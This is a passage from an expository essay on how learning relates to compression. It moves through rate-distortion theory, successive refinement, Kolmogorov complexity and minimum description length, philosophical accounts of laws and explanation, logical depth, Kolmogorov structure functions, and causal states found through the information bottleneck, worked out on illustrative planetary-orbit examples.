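When a larger budget does bring more detail, the distortion measure determines where that detail goes. Suppose the astronomer records three unrelated Gaussian quantities, with variances of 16, 4 and 1, and scores her summary by the total squared error. The best code follows a rule called reverse water-filling. As TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* explains, the rule sets a common level of error and gives no bits to any quantity whose variance is below that level.

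With one bit for each set of three values, she should assign it to the first quantity, which reduces that quantity's squared error from 16 to 4. With three bits, she should assign two to the first quantity and one to the second, which reduces both errors to 1. She should assign nothing to the third quantity until she has more than three bits.

If she wrote the third quantity in units ten times smaller, its variance would be 100 and it would be the first to receive bits. This would change the score but nothing about the planet. Similarly, the discrepancy of eight minutes of arc that led Kepler to abandon circles was tiny beside the planet's movement across the sky. A code designed to minimise squared error in the planet's position would describe that movement first and the discrepancy last.

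The allocation is more complicated when the quantities are related. Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues, in *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria*, analyse pairs of correlated Gaussian quantities, each with its own limit on squared error. If the limit on the second quantity is loose enough, the best code describes only the first, and the receiver estimates the second from it. With variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, one bit about the first quantity reduces its squared error to 0.25 and, with no bits used to describe the second, reduces the second's to 0.52.

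This saving depends on a correlation between the two quantities, so a good lossy code can exploit structure as well as discard detail. But the theory takes the correlation as given and doesn't cover how a learner would discover it.

### When the best finer summary cuts across the coarser one

If finer concepts are subdivisions of coarser ones, as oaks and birches are subdivisions of trees, a learner that received more bits would keep its old classes and split them. Information theorists study whether it can do this without wasting bits, a problem they call successive refinement. To waste none, the first summary must use R(D₁) bits, the fewest possible for its distortion D₁, and the added bits must bring the total to R(D₂), the fewest possible for the smaller distortion D₂.

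Equitz and Cover begin with an encoder that summarises one Gaussian value at a time. In units of the standard deviation, the best one-bit summary makes a single cut at 0. The best two-bit summary keeps that cut and adds two more, at about ±0.98. The best three-bit summary keeps the cut at 0 but replaces the other two with cuts at about ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. As a result, the values 0.6 and 1.0 fall into different classes with two bits but the same class with three.

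So the best summary on a larger budget can group cases that the best summary on a smaller budget separated. The learner can avoid this by keeping the old boundaries and splitting each class in two, but its average error would then be slightly larger than the best possible.

The conflict disappears for Gaussian values if the encoder handles long runs of them together. Equitz and Cover prove that successive refinement then needs no extra bits. They prove the same for any source with finitely many letters when each wrong letter counts as an error of 1. Encoding in stages also takes much less work. To encode ten values at two bits each, an encoder working in a single step compares the data with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidate summaries. An encoder that uses one bit per value in each of two steps needs only 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 comparisons, though with runs as short as ten the result is only approximately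 optimal.

Equitz and Cover's general condition is that the value, the fine summary and the coarse summary form a Markov chain, in that order. This means that someone who has the fine summary learns nothing more about the value from the coarse one. Equivalently, that person could produce the coarse summary from the fine one and some random choices, without looking at the value.

The counterexample is a source with three values, 1, 2 and 3, in which 2 is rare and the other two are equally likely. The distortion is the distance between the value and its summary. Suppose 2 has a probability of 0.1. With no information, the safest guess is 2, because it is never wrong by more than one. With very few bits per value, the best summary uses 2 as a hedge, along with 1 and 3. Above about 0.04 bits per value, it uses only 1 and 3. The label 2 returns above about 0.79 bits, when the budget is large enough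 to make the rare middle value worth identifying. Between those two points, the learner has more bits than before but uses fewer labels, and the two labels can't reproduce everything that the three carried.

*Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) mentions another failure, for symmetric mixtures of Gaussians under squared error. Nayak and colleagues find that even correlated Gaussian pairs can fail. When the permitted errors are fairly large, the best summary of a pair is in effect a single number that combines the two quantities. A later summary of the same kind can build on it without loss only if the relative weights stay the same. If the user starts to care more about one of the quantities, some of the bits already used are the wrong ones.

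Lastras and Berger (2001), in *All sources are nearly successively refinable*, prove a limit on the loss from these failures. Under squared error, with independent values, a learner can always refine in stages using at most half an extra bit per value at each stage. That is little for a learner that uses ten bits for each value but a lot for one that uses a single bit, because half a bit is enough to halve the squared error for a Gaussian quantity. Nayak and colleagues found smaller losses for their pairs, at most 0.161 bits, except in the extreme case where the first stage describes only one quantity and the second stage only the other, when the loss could reach half a bit.

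Most of this work assumes that the source's probabilities are known, but real learners seldom know them. *Successive Refinement for Lossy Compression of Individual Sequences* (2025) studies the same problem for a single fixed sequence, without assuming a probabilistic source.

Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, study a version of the theory in which a good summary keeps information about some other quantity, such as whether food is edible or what will happen in the future. They generated small random problems, computed the best summaries at many budgets and measured how much of each coarse summary the finer ones discarded. Exact refinement often failed, but even for the worst pair of budgets, the loss was typically around 1% of the information the two summaries held between them, and it never exceeded 5.4%.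 The loss often fell sharply just after the budget became large enough for a class to split. The largest problems had only 20 source values, and Charvin and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold in more complex settings.

They compare the effect to teaching, where advanced students sometimes have to unlearn what they learned as beginners, even though the simple version was best for anyone who was going to stop there. They also show that if a finer summary refines a coarser one, it allows decisions that are at least as good in every task. If it doesn't, the coarser summary is better for some task. With the Gaussian cuts, for example, two bits are more useful than three for a bet on whether the value exceeds 0.98.

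## Shorter programs and unifying laws

Rate-distortion theory describes averages over a source with known probabilities. The astronomer has a single table, which wasn't drawn at random from a set of possible tables. Kolmogorov defined his measure partly for cases like this. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) recount in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that he thought Shannon's theory suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but couldn't see how to apply it to the information in a novel. Program length applies to a single novel or table, so it is a natural basis for a theory of structural compression.

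### The length of the shortest program

In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }.

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The program p includes any data it needs, l(p) is its length in bits, and U(p) = x means that when U runs p, it prints x and then halts. The formula does not limit how long p may run or how long it takes to find p.

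A related quantity, K(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x as input. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a long random string x and a string y = 3x. Either string alone needs a program about as long as itself. But someone who already has x needs only a few more bits to describe y, because "multiply by three" is a short program. Similarly, when a law links two sets of observations, describing the second set takes few extra bits once the first is recorded.

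For data from a random source, the length of the shortest program nearly equals the entropy. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, so the shortest program that outputs a record of 1,000 tosses is usually a little under half as long as the record.

### Two-part codes and the price of a model

The astronomer's lossless description had two parts, a model and a list of errors. The general form of this two-part code uses a set S of strings as the model, with the data x as one of its members:

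K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + c.

The first term is the length of the shortest program that generates S. The second is the number of bits needed to pick out x from the |S| members. The constant c covers the instructions for combining the two parts and doesn't depend on x.

Suppose 900 out of 1,000 tosses landed heads. One possible model is the set of all sequences of 1,000 tosses with exactly 900 heads. Ignoring a few fixed instructions, it takes about 10 bits to state the number 900 and about 464 to pick out the right sequence, or 474 in total. A model containing every sequence of 1,000 tosses takes almost no bits to state, but picking out the right sequence then takes 1,000 bits, and the model does not capture the coin's bias. If the model contains only the actual record, no bits are needed to pick it out, but the description of the model includes every accident of the tosses. The total can be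 as short as for the 900-heads model, so separating regularity from accident requires a further tool, Kolmogorov's structure function.

Nobody can calculate K in general, so statisticians use a more practical version. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects from a class of candidate models the H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H).

L(H) is the length of the model H, and L(D|H) is the length of the data D when encoded using the model. Both lengths are measured using an agreed code that a computer can evaluate.

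Under MDL, a more complex model is justified only if it saves more bits of error than it adds to the description. If an astronomer adds one more circle to an old model of an orbit built from circles, the 20-bit values for its radius, speed and starting angle add 60 bits. With 1,000 observations, and so 2,000 coordinates, the circle has to save more than 0.03 bits of error per coordinate, which means reducing the typical error by about 2%. With only 20 observations, it would have to save more than 1.5 bits per coordinate, which means reducing the typical error by about 65%. A longer record can therefore justify a more complicated model, and astronomers using MDL could still have kept adding circles. To do better than the circles, a rival model had to fit the same observations with fewer numbers, as Kepler's ellipse did.

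The same arithmetic applies to one of the laws that McAllister says fail to compress their data. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, reports that Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits matched Balmer's data only to within one part in 40,000. A formula that accurate supplies roughly the first 15 binary digits of each wavelength, so it shortens the overall description if it predicts enough wavelengths to make up for its own length.

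### The planetary table in bits

The bit counts for planets below are illustrative, and the program lengths are convenient round numbers. The raw table for one planet takes 40,000 bits. Five numbers fix the planet's path in the plane of its orbit: two for its starting position, two for its starting velocity and one for the strength of the Sun's pull. At 20 bits each, which is precise enough for a few revolutions, they take 100 bits. A longer record would need more digits. The leftover errors take 10,000 bits. If a program that traces an ellipse takes 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of eight bits each, the total is 11,100 bits, a little over a quarter of the table.

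The astronomer needs 40 numbers, or 800 bits, to describe eight planets, each with its own ellipse. But the Sun's pull (the gravitational constant multiplied by the Sun's mass) is the same for all of them, if she ignores the planets' much weaker pulls on each other. She can state it once and give four other numbers for each planet, which takes 33 numbers, or 660 bits, and saves 140 bits.

That is about as long as 17 characters of program text. If the program for gravitation is even 18 characters longer than the program for ellipses, the eight separate ellipses give the shorter description. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit, gives the same saving without involving a force, because it also makes one number per planet redundant.

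The comparison changes when the law covers other kinds of motion. Suppose the program for gravitation takes 2,000 bits, and without it the astronomer needs separate 1,000-bit programs for ellipses, comets on open curves and falling stones. The table leaves out the measurement errors and the stones' starting positions and speeds, which take the same number of bits either way.

| Motions covered so far | Separate rules | One law of gravitation |
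|---|---|---|
| Eight planets | 1,800 bits | 2,660 bits |
| Adding Jupiter's four largest moons | 2,200 bits | 3,000 bits |
| Adding 20 comets | 5,200 bits | 4,600 bits |
| Adding stones falling on Earth | 6,220 bits | 4,640 bits |

Separate rules can describe the moons with the existing ellipse program, so the law saves only a little there, by using one number for Jupiter's pull across all of them. The comets need a new program under separate rules, and adding them makes the law the shorter description. The stones need another program under separate rules, plus a number for the rate of fall. The law needs only the strength of the Earth's pull and the Earth's radius to calculate that rate.

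In this sense, unification is compression across domains. The law of gravitation adds to the total program length only once, however many kinds of motion it covers, while separate rules add length for each kind. If the program for gravitation were longer, the law would have to cover more domains before the total was shorter than with separate rules.

The final saving of 1,580 bits is small compared with the errors, which take 320,000 bits for the 32 planets, moons and comets if each has a table like the first planet's. Almost all of the compression comes from replacing the tables with separate curves. Replacing the curves with a law shortens the result by only about half a percent, so a learner scored only on total length gains little by finding the law. This may matter for neural networks trained on orbits.

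But counting past data understates the value of the law of gravitation, because the law also predicts new observations. The orbits of Mars's moons show how strongly the planet pulls. Combined with the planet's radius, this predicts how fast a stone would fall there before anyone has dropped one. Separate rules for moons and stones would not allow this prediction.

### Explanation as unification

Philosophers of science have reached a similar idea by asking what makes a theory explanatory. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, uses the kinetic theory of gases as an example. Gases approximately obey the Boyle–Charles law, which relates their pressure, volume and temperature. They also diffuse at rates given by Graham's law and have characteristic heat capacities. In kinetic theory, all of this follows from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics.

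Friedman argues that the theory improves our understanding because it replaces three independent brute facts with one. If it yielded only the Boyle–Charles law, it would just replace one brute fact with another. The same laws of mechanics also yield Kepler's laws for planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. For Friedman, the basic facts can be unfamiliar, even as strange as those of quantum mechanics, provided there are fewer of them.

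Facts are hard to count. Someone could call the Boyle–Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws a single law by joining them with "and". Friedman replies that the combined sentence splits into parts that scientists could accept on separate grounds, so it still counts as at least four laws. He admits that he has little to say about what makes grounds separate, and other philosophers later found technical problems with his definition. Counting bits instead of facts avoids the difficulty, because joining the four laws with "and" doesn't shorten the text.

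Kitcher argues in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* that science explains by deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. A pattern is a derivation with blanks, plus instructions for filling them and a note of which steps follow from which. One line of a pattern in genetics might be "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", meaning that organisms with two copies of gene version A develop trait P. Replacing A with the sickling gene and P with sickle-cell anaemia gives one instance.

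The patterns also have to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can go in the blanks. Otherwise a single pattern could fit every argument. Kitcher doesn't specify how to trade off the number of patterns, their stringency and the number of conclusions, but description length suggests a way. The astronomer writes each pattern once, like a subroutine in a program, and writes out the contents of the blanks each time she uses it. A pattern loose enough to fit any argument doesn't shorten the description, because she has to write the whole argument in the blanks every time.

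David Lewis's account of laws needs a similar exchange rate. In 1973 he proposed that the laws of nature belong to the true deductive system that best combines simplicity with strength, which is roughly how much the system implies about the world. A system can have one without the other, as an almanac has strength and pure logic has simplicity. In a passage quoted in *A Formal Analysis of the Best System Account of Lawhood*, Lewis asks for "as much of both as truth and our way of balancing will permit".

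*Best Systems in Lawless Worlds* (2025) notes the common complaint that Lewis specifies neither how to measure simplicity nor how to balance it against strength. Lewis hoped that, "if nature is kind", one system would be best under any reasonable standard. In *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, Wheeler (2016) proposes measuring simplicity by compression. By this measure, Newton's laws are more fundamental than Kepler's because they compress data about motion on Earth as well as in the heavens. A two-part code also determines how to balance simplicity against strength, since a longer law is worth having if it shortens the rest of the description by more bits than it adds.

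In his 2019 paper, Wheeler goes further and identifies the laws of nature with the algorithms in the best possible compression of all empirical data. He allows scientists to use lossy laws as well. A pendulum of length l, for example, takes a time of

T = 2π√(l/g)

to swing back and forth, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out friction, air resistance and the width of the swing. For a pendulum that swings 20 degrees to either side, the last omission alone makes the answer about 0.8% too short. The formula compresses structure and drops detail at once, and scientists accept the error because the rule is so easy to use.

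### Length depends on the language

A program that is short in one language may be long in another. If the astronomer's programming language has a built-in command for ellipses, her ellipse program gets shorter, and the law of gravitation has to cover more domains before it gives a shorter program overall.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages, the complexities K₁ and K₂ that they assign to a string x satisfy

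|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the languages but not on x. The proof uses a compiler, a program that translates from one language to another. A programmer who works in LISP can run the shortest Java program for x by putting a Java compiler in front of it. So the shortest LISP program is at most one compiler longer than the shortest Java program, and the same argument works in the other direction.

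The theorem is more useful for long data than for small differences in program length. A compiler may take tens of thousands of bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the law's 1,580-bit advantage in the planetary example would hold in another language, let alone the 140-bit saving from a shared solar pull. But as the law covers more domains, its advantage can keep growing while C stays the same.

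Lewis described an extreme case in which any complete theory of the world, however complicated, can be shortened to "everything is F". The predicate F is invented to apply to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. He ruled out such predicates by requiring basic terms to refer to "perfectly natural" properties, those that mark real divisions in the world. Critics reply that scientists have no way to check which properties these are.

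Wheeler doesn't think the invariance theorem alone solves this problem, because in a finite universe a perverse choice of language can make C as large as anyone likes. His solution is to count the length of the translation program. A scientist who works in language A compares two descriptions of her data: her own theory, and her rival's theory plus a program that translates it into language A. If the second description is shorter, she has reason, by her own standards, to switch to her rival's theory.

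Wheeler rejects "everything is F" because nobody can construct the translation program. A simpler reason is that such a program would have to spell out everything F leaves unstated, so the text saved in the theory would reappear in the translation. His test can still be inconclusive. If the difference in length between two theories is smaller than the length of the translation program, each scientist may find her own theory shorter.

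### Nobody can compute the shortest program

The proof that K is uncomputable resembles the puzzle about "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in thirteen. Suppose some program could calculate the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. If this second program were 10,000 bits long, it would be a 10,000-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits. So the first program can't exist.

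Mathematical proof doesn't remove this limit. Grünwald and Vitányi show that a sound formal system whose rules fit in f bits can't prove that any string much longer than f bits is incompressible.

This matters less in practice than it might seem, because scientists usually compare the theories they have, which requires only the lengths of actual descriptions. A compression program such as gzip gives an upper bound on K once the length of the decompressor is added, and MDL works with models simple enough to compare. But the result depends on the chosen class of models, so if the class contains only arrangements of circles, MDL can only find the best of those.

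### A short theory may be false or fail to explain

MDL can select a false theory over a true one. General relativity describes Mercury's orbit better than Newton's law because it accounts for an extra turning of the orbit by 43 arcseconds per century, or about a tenth of an arcsecond per revolution. Over a few revolutions, this correction is too small to show in the astronomer's table, where one unit in the fifteenth digit of a coordinate is about 13 arcseconds as seen from the Sun. Relativity would therefore not shorten her list of errors, and if it took more text to state than Newton's law, MDL would select Newton's law.

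Grünwald and Vitányi answer that MDL's version of Occam's razor is a strategy, not a belief that the world is simple. They cite theorems by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover showing that MDL will eventually find the distribution that produced the data, if it is in the class of models under consideration. The proof requires the preference for short models. They add that it is wise to prefer simple models while data are scarce, even when the true distribution is very complicated. Choosing Newton's law from a short table is therefore a reasonable mistake, which a long enough series of accurate observations would correct.

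The charge that short descriptions need not explain anything is harder to answer. Compression is good at removing irrelevant detail. In an example Kitcher discusses, a magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. "All hexed salt dissolves" is true and implies the result, but dropping "hexed" gives a shorter rule that covers more cases.

The direction of explanation is a harder problem. A flagpole's height and the Sun's position explain the length of the pole's shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height, even though the same laws of optics can be used to calculate either one from the other. Kitcher replies that science already derives the sizes of objects from how they originated and what happened to them afterwards. This pattern also covers objects that cast no shadow, so a separate pattern for deriving sizes from shadows would make the description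 longer without yielding new conclusions.

That works for flagpoles but not for planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes an objection by Eric Barnes. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an astronomer can calculate the planets' positions today from next year's, or next year's from today's. Both derivations use the same laws and the same kinds of information, but people ordinarily regard only the forward one as an explanation. The bit count is the same with five numbers for the last date in the table as with five for the first.

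A defender of unification could accept that fundamental physics has no preferred direction, but Kitcher wants to recover ordinary judgements about causes. Description length alone can't do this. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, and so shortens a record of the weather, without causing the storm. Wesley Salmon, the best-known advocate of the view that explanations describe causes, thought that the causal and unification approaches could largely be reconciled, in what he called a "rapprochement" (Salmon 1990). These examples suggest that compression identifies which facts belong together, but that finding out which of them produce the others takes further evidence, such as the results of an intervention.

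### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how organised something is, because sequences of coin tosses score highest. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann pointed out that a text typed at random by monkeys needs a longer program than an equally long passage of Shakespeare. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, therefore recommends logical depth, which is based on how long it takes to compute an object from a concise description.

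Imagine feeding a universal computer random bits as its program. P(x) is the probability that it prints x and halts, and Pₜ(x) is the probability that it does so within t steps. Bennett calls x "t deep with b bits confidence" if

Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

For b = 10, programs that finish within t steps account for less than 1/1,024 of the total probability of producing x. Short programs contribute most to that total, because random bits are more likely to form them. A deep object is therefore very unlikely to have come from a short, fast program.

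Defining depth as the running time of the shortest program could make it unstable, because a program only a few bits longer might run far faster, and a slight change of computer could reverse which of the two is shorter. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that using two parameters, one for time and one for confidence, makes depth stable under small changes to the object or the computer.

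A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it, and a program that contains the string can print it at once. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of π. They look random, but a short program produces them by calculating π and throwing away the first million digits. He notes that nobody had proved them deep, because an equally short but faster program might exist.

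Age alone doesn't make an object deep. An old rock may have changed so uneventfully that a computer could simulate its history quickly, whereas a fossil is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is very unlikely to.

Making predictions from a compact scientific law can still take a lot of computation. One equation gives a single planet's position on any date, so calculating the thousandth position takes about as much work as the second. With three or more bodies, astronomers normally have to calculate forward in small steps.

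A rule can be far shorter than the law of gravitation and still take a lot of computation to apply. In Stephen Wolfram's Rule 30, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. If the first row has a single cell on, computing the thousandth row directly means computing every row before it, which takes about a million cell updates. Wheeler points out that someone who saw only a small patch of the pattern might not be able to compress it, even though the whole pattern follows from a simple rule.

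Bennett gives a more extreme example. Physicists have shown that a single particle bouncing around a suitably complicated box can imitate any digital computer. One can choose its starting point so that it enters a certain region if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. The laws of motion are short and the starting point is known, but predicting whether the particle will ever enter that region means determining whether White has such a strategy.

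Kolmogorov complexity ignores how much computation a description requires, and so does an account of laws based only on total length. Some philosophers want laws to reflect the needs of the people who use them. In *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, Dorst argues that Lewis's balance of simplicity and strength is the wrong standard and proposes one based on prediction. In *Best-System Laws, Explanation, and Unification*, Blanchard responds to the wider programme by arguing that treating laws as tools for creatures with our limitations makes it hard to understand how fundamental physicists work. They often value a unifying law long before anyone can calculate much with it.

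For everyday predictions, people often prefer a longer description that is quicker to use. Navigators carried printed almanacs of the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, although the laws used to calculate those positions would have taken up much less space.

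## Where the two senses coincide

A good law also groups cases together. The law of gravitation groups a moon with a falling stone and leaves out what either is made of. If every law does this, the line between coarse-graining and structural compression may not be sharp.

The planetary record shows that this objection is partly right. The rule of motion and its starting values fix the first 15 digits of each coordinate and leave the last five open. They therefore specify a huge set of possible tables, which all describe the same orbit and differ only in their errors. An astronomer who knows no physics can specify the same set by listing the first 15 digits of every coordinate, but her list takes 30,000 bits, while the rule and starting values take about 1,100. So coarse-graining groups cases together, and structural compression finds a short way to specify the group.

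### Sets as models

Kolmogorov combined these two questions in a proposal of 1974, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, later worked out in detail. The model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. Only sets whose shortest description, K(S), takes at most α bits are allowed. The structure function gives the size of the smallest such set, measured by its logarithm:

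h(α) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

Picking x out of S takes log₂|S| bits, so h(α) is the length of the second part of a two-part code whose model may take up to α bits.

Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a string with 0 in every odd position and coin tosses in the even positions. Suppose the string has 1,000 digits, and suppose it takes 20 bits to state this length and another 30 to state the rule about odd positions. These bit counts are invented. For now, the only models allowed are sets that fix the digits in certain positions and leave the others free.

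| Set S | Bits to describe S | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 digits | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Strings with 0 in every odd position | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| The same, with the first 100 coin tosses fixed | 150 | 400 | 550 |
| x alone | 550 | 0 | 550 |

A string is typical of a set S if nothing singles it out from the other members. More exactly, the shortest program that picks it out of S must be about log₂|S| bits long. The string x is not typical of the set of all 1,000-digit strings, because 530 bits are enough to pick it out (30 for the rule and 500 for the coin tosses). It is typical of the set of strings with 0 in every odd position. A string in that set with twice as many 1s as 0s in its even positions would not be typical, because a program could use the imbalance to pick it out with about 460 bits.

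Typicality isn't enough to make a set a good model. Suppose S contains only x and one other string of the same kind. Then x is typical of S, since it takes one bit to say which of the two it is, but describing the pair takes about 1,050 bits. A set is optimal if its two-part code is about as short as the shortest program for x:

K(S) + log₂|S| ≈ K(x).

The pair fails this test by about 500 bits, while the last three sets in the table pass. One of them is the set containing only x, whose description lists every coin toss.

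To exclude models like that, Kolmogorov's theory uses the optimal set with the shortest description, and this description is the minimal sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to the question asked. For example, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for how biased a coin is. In the example, the minimal sufficient statistic is the 50-bit description of the strings with 0 in every odd position. By the same rule, we choose between the tied models of the coin that landed heads 900 times in 1,000 by taking the set of all sequences with 900 heads, which takes far fewer bits to describe than the record alone.

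### Structure first, then noise

The structure function shows what a learner gains from a longer model. In the example, when α = 20, the smallest set is the set of all strings, and picking out x takes 1,000 bits. With slightly more than 20 bits, the learner can do no better than fix a few digits one at a time. At 50 bits, the model can include the rule about odd positions, and the number of bits needed to pick out x drops abruptly to 500. After that, each extra bit in the model records one more coin toss, so the model and the bits needed to pick out x still total 550 bits until the model contains only x.

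Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that this pattern is general. When the model is shorter than the minimal sufficient statistic, even the best set fails to capture some of the regularity in the data, and the extra bits in a longer model describe only noise. They also prove that, among models of a given length, the smallest set fits x as well as any other, apart from small logarithmic terms. For instance, the two-part code that uses the set of all strings is 470 bits longer than the shortest program for x, and x also falls 470 bits short of being typical of that set. So a learner that looks for the shortest description also finds the best-fitting category.

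The structure function is a form of lossy compression. In *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat the set S as a summary of x and log₂|S| as the distortion. The structure function then gives the smallest possible distortion at each rate.

The curve for an individual string behaves differently from Shannon's averages, for which each extra bit reduces the distortion by no more than the bit before. In the example, the 30 bits that state the rule reduce the distortion by 500. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that an individual string's curve can have almost any shape, although the differences partly disappear when averaged over many strings. A learner that has gained little from its last few bits may therefore be close to a rule that would reduce the distortion by hundreds.

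A picture of rain illustrates lossy compression. The sender transmits only the fact that the picture shows rain, and the receiver draws the drops at random. The new picture has different drops but all the regularities of the old one. If the channel has room for the minimal sufficient statistic, the sender can drop the noise and keep all the structure, so a good coarse-graining and a good model are the same thing. If the channel is narrower than that, the sender must drop some of the structure too.

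### The class of models has to be limited

The example allowed only sets that fix the digits in certain positions. Epstein (2024) argues in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* that without some such limit, the structure function doesn't separate structure from noise for the strings found in nature.

A simplified version of his argument uses the planetary table, which has a program of about 11,100 bits that runs quickly. The table therefore belongs to the set of everything that programs of up to 11,100 bits can print within some enormous but easily stated number of steps. A short program, say 200 bits, can list this set. The set has fewer than 2 × 2^11,100 members, so about 11,100 bits are enough to pick out the table. The total is about 11,300 bits, which is close enough to the minimum that the theory counts the set as optimal. The set's description is much shorter than the 1,100 bits of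 the rule of motion, but it contains nothing about planets. The rule is instead encoded in the bits that pick out the table, which were supposed to be noise.

The argument fails for some strings, such as those whose shortest programs run for an extremely long time. *Algorithmic Statistics* describes rare strings whose simplest adequate model is as complex as the string itself. Epstein excludes such cases by assuming a postulate of Leonid Levin's, which implies that they don't occur in the physical world. A related problem, shown in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009), is that a minimal sufficient statistic can contain information about which programs eventually halt, which is not what a scientist would normally mean by the structure of the data.

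Epstein concludes that separating a model from noise requires substantially limiting the models considered, as in the MDL principle. This is convincing, and scientists already impose such limits. For example, an astronomer compares circles with ellipses, not with all the outputs of short programs. But the boundary between structure and noise then depends partly on which models she is willing to consider.

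### Causal states

For a learner that watches a stream of data, the future provides a natural test of relevance. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, start from causal states, which group past histories by their forecasts. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that might happen next:

P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂).

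Despite the name, causal states don't identify causes. They reflect anything that helps with the forecast, including a falling barometer.

*Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) gives the example of a source that emits 0s and 1s with equal probability, except that after a 0 it always emits a 1. Only the last digit matters for forecasting, so there are two causal states. Storing the state takes 0.92 bits on average, compared with 2.25 bits for the last three digits, so the grouping discards 59% of the information in those digits without making the forecast worse. This is coarse-graining, because the three digits can't be recovered from the state, but the two states also capture all the structure that links the past to the future.

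Causal states are the minimal sufficient statistic for forecasting, meaning that no other grouping of pasts forecasts as well with fewer bits. They are also easy to update, because the current state and the next digit determine the next state. Many other summaries lack this property. In *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, Feng and Meng (2026) give the example of a count of the 1s among the last n digits. For n = 1,000, the count fits in ten bits, but updating it means subtracting the digit that is about to leave the window, so the learner also has to remember something about the digits. Feng and Meng prove that, for one type of source, keeping the count accurate to within a fixed error takes a number of bits proportional to n.

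### How the trade-off recovers causal states

A learner may not have enough memory to store the causal state exactly. To find the best approximation, Still and Crutchfield use the information bottleneck, a method for summarising one thing while keeping information about another. Here the learner replaces the past with a summary R and wants to keep information about the future. It chooses R to minimise

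I(past; R) + β × I(past; future | R).

The first term is the number of bits R keeps about the past. The other information term is the information the past carries about the future that R does not keep, and it is zero if R forecasts as well as the whole past. β sets how much a lost bit of information about the future matters compared with a bit of memory.

Because the learner computes the summary R from the past alone, the missed information equals I(past; future) − I(R; future). The source fixes I(past; future), so the learner can reduce the missed information only by increasing I(R; future). The best summary therefore keeps as much information as possible about the future and as little as possible about the past.

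The solution has the same form as Genewein and Braun's equation for an agent that pays for information:

p(r | past) = p(r) × e^(−β D(past, r)) / Z(past).

Here r is a state of R, Z plays the same role as before, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast from the full past and the forecast from state r.

To see what happens as β grows, take one past and compare two states, r and s:

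p(r | past) / p(s | past) = p(r)/p(s) × e^(β[D(past, s) − D(past, r)]).

If r gives the better forecast, D(past, r) is smaller, so the ratio grows without limit as β increases. In the limit, each past is assigned with certainty to the state whose forecast is closest to its own. If there are enough states, every distinct forecast can have its own state, and then D is zero for every past. Because each state has only one forecast, two pasts then share a state exactly when their forecasts are the same. The resulting groups of pasts are the causal states.

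As in Genewein and Braun's grid example, this works only if memory use is penalized. In the source where a 1 always follows a 0, a learner could give each of the five possible three-digit pasts its own state and forecast equally well, but it would use 1.33 more bits of memory than with two states. The penalty for that extra memory, in bits of forecasting, is 1.33/β, which shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero. As Still and colleagues point out, accurate forecasting alone therefore doesn't lead a learner to the causal states.

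### When finer categories stop helping

Still and Crutchfield test the method on a source with a longer memory. A 0 always follows a 1. After one 0, the probability that the next digit is a 1 is 1/4, after two 0s it is 1/3, and after three it is 3/8. After i 0s in a row it is

i / (2(i + 1)),

which approaches 1/2. (Still and Crutchfield use the labels 0 and 1 the other way round.) To forecast as well as possible, an observer needs only the number of 0s since the last 1.

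They computed the best summaries for five-digit pasts and two-digit futures. The source can produce 13 such pasts. The most detailed model uses six states, one for each count from zero to four and one for five or more. They started with a low β and raised it in small steps, recomputing the solution each time so that states could split as forecasting became more important.

| States | Memory of the past | Predictive information lost |
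|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 2.46 bits | none |
| 4 | 1.92 bits | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 bits | 2% |
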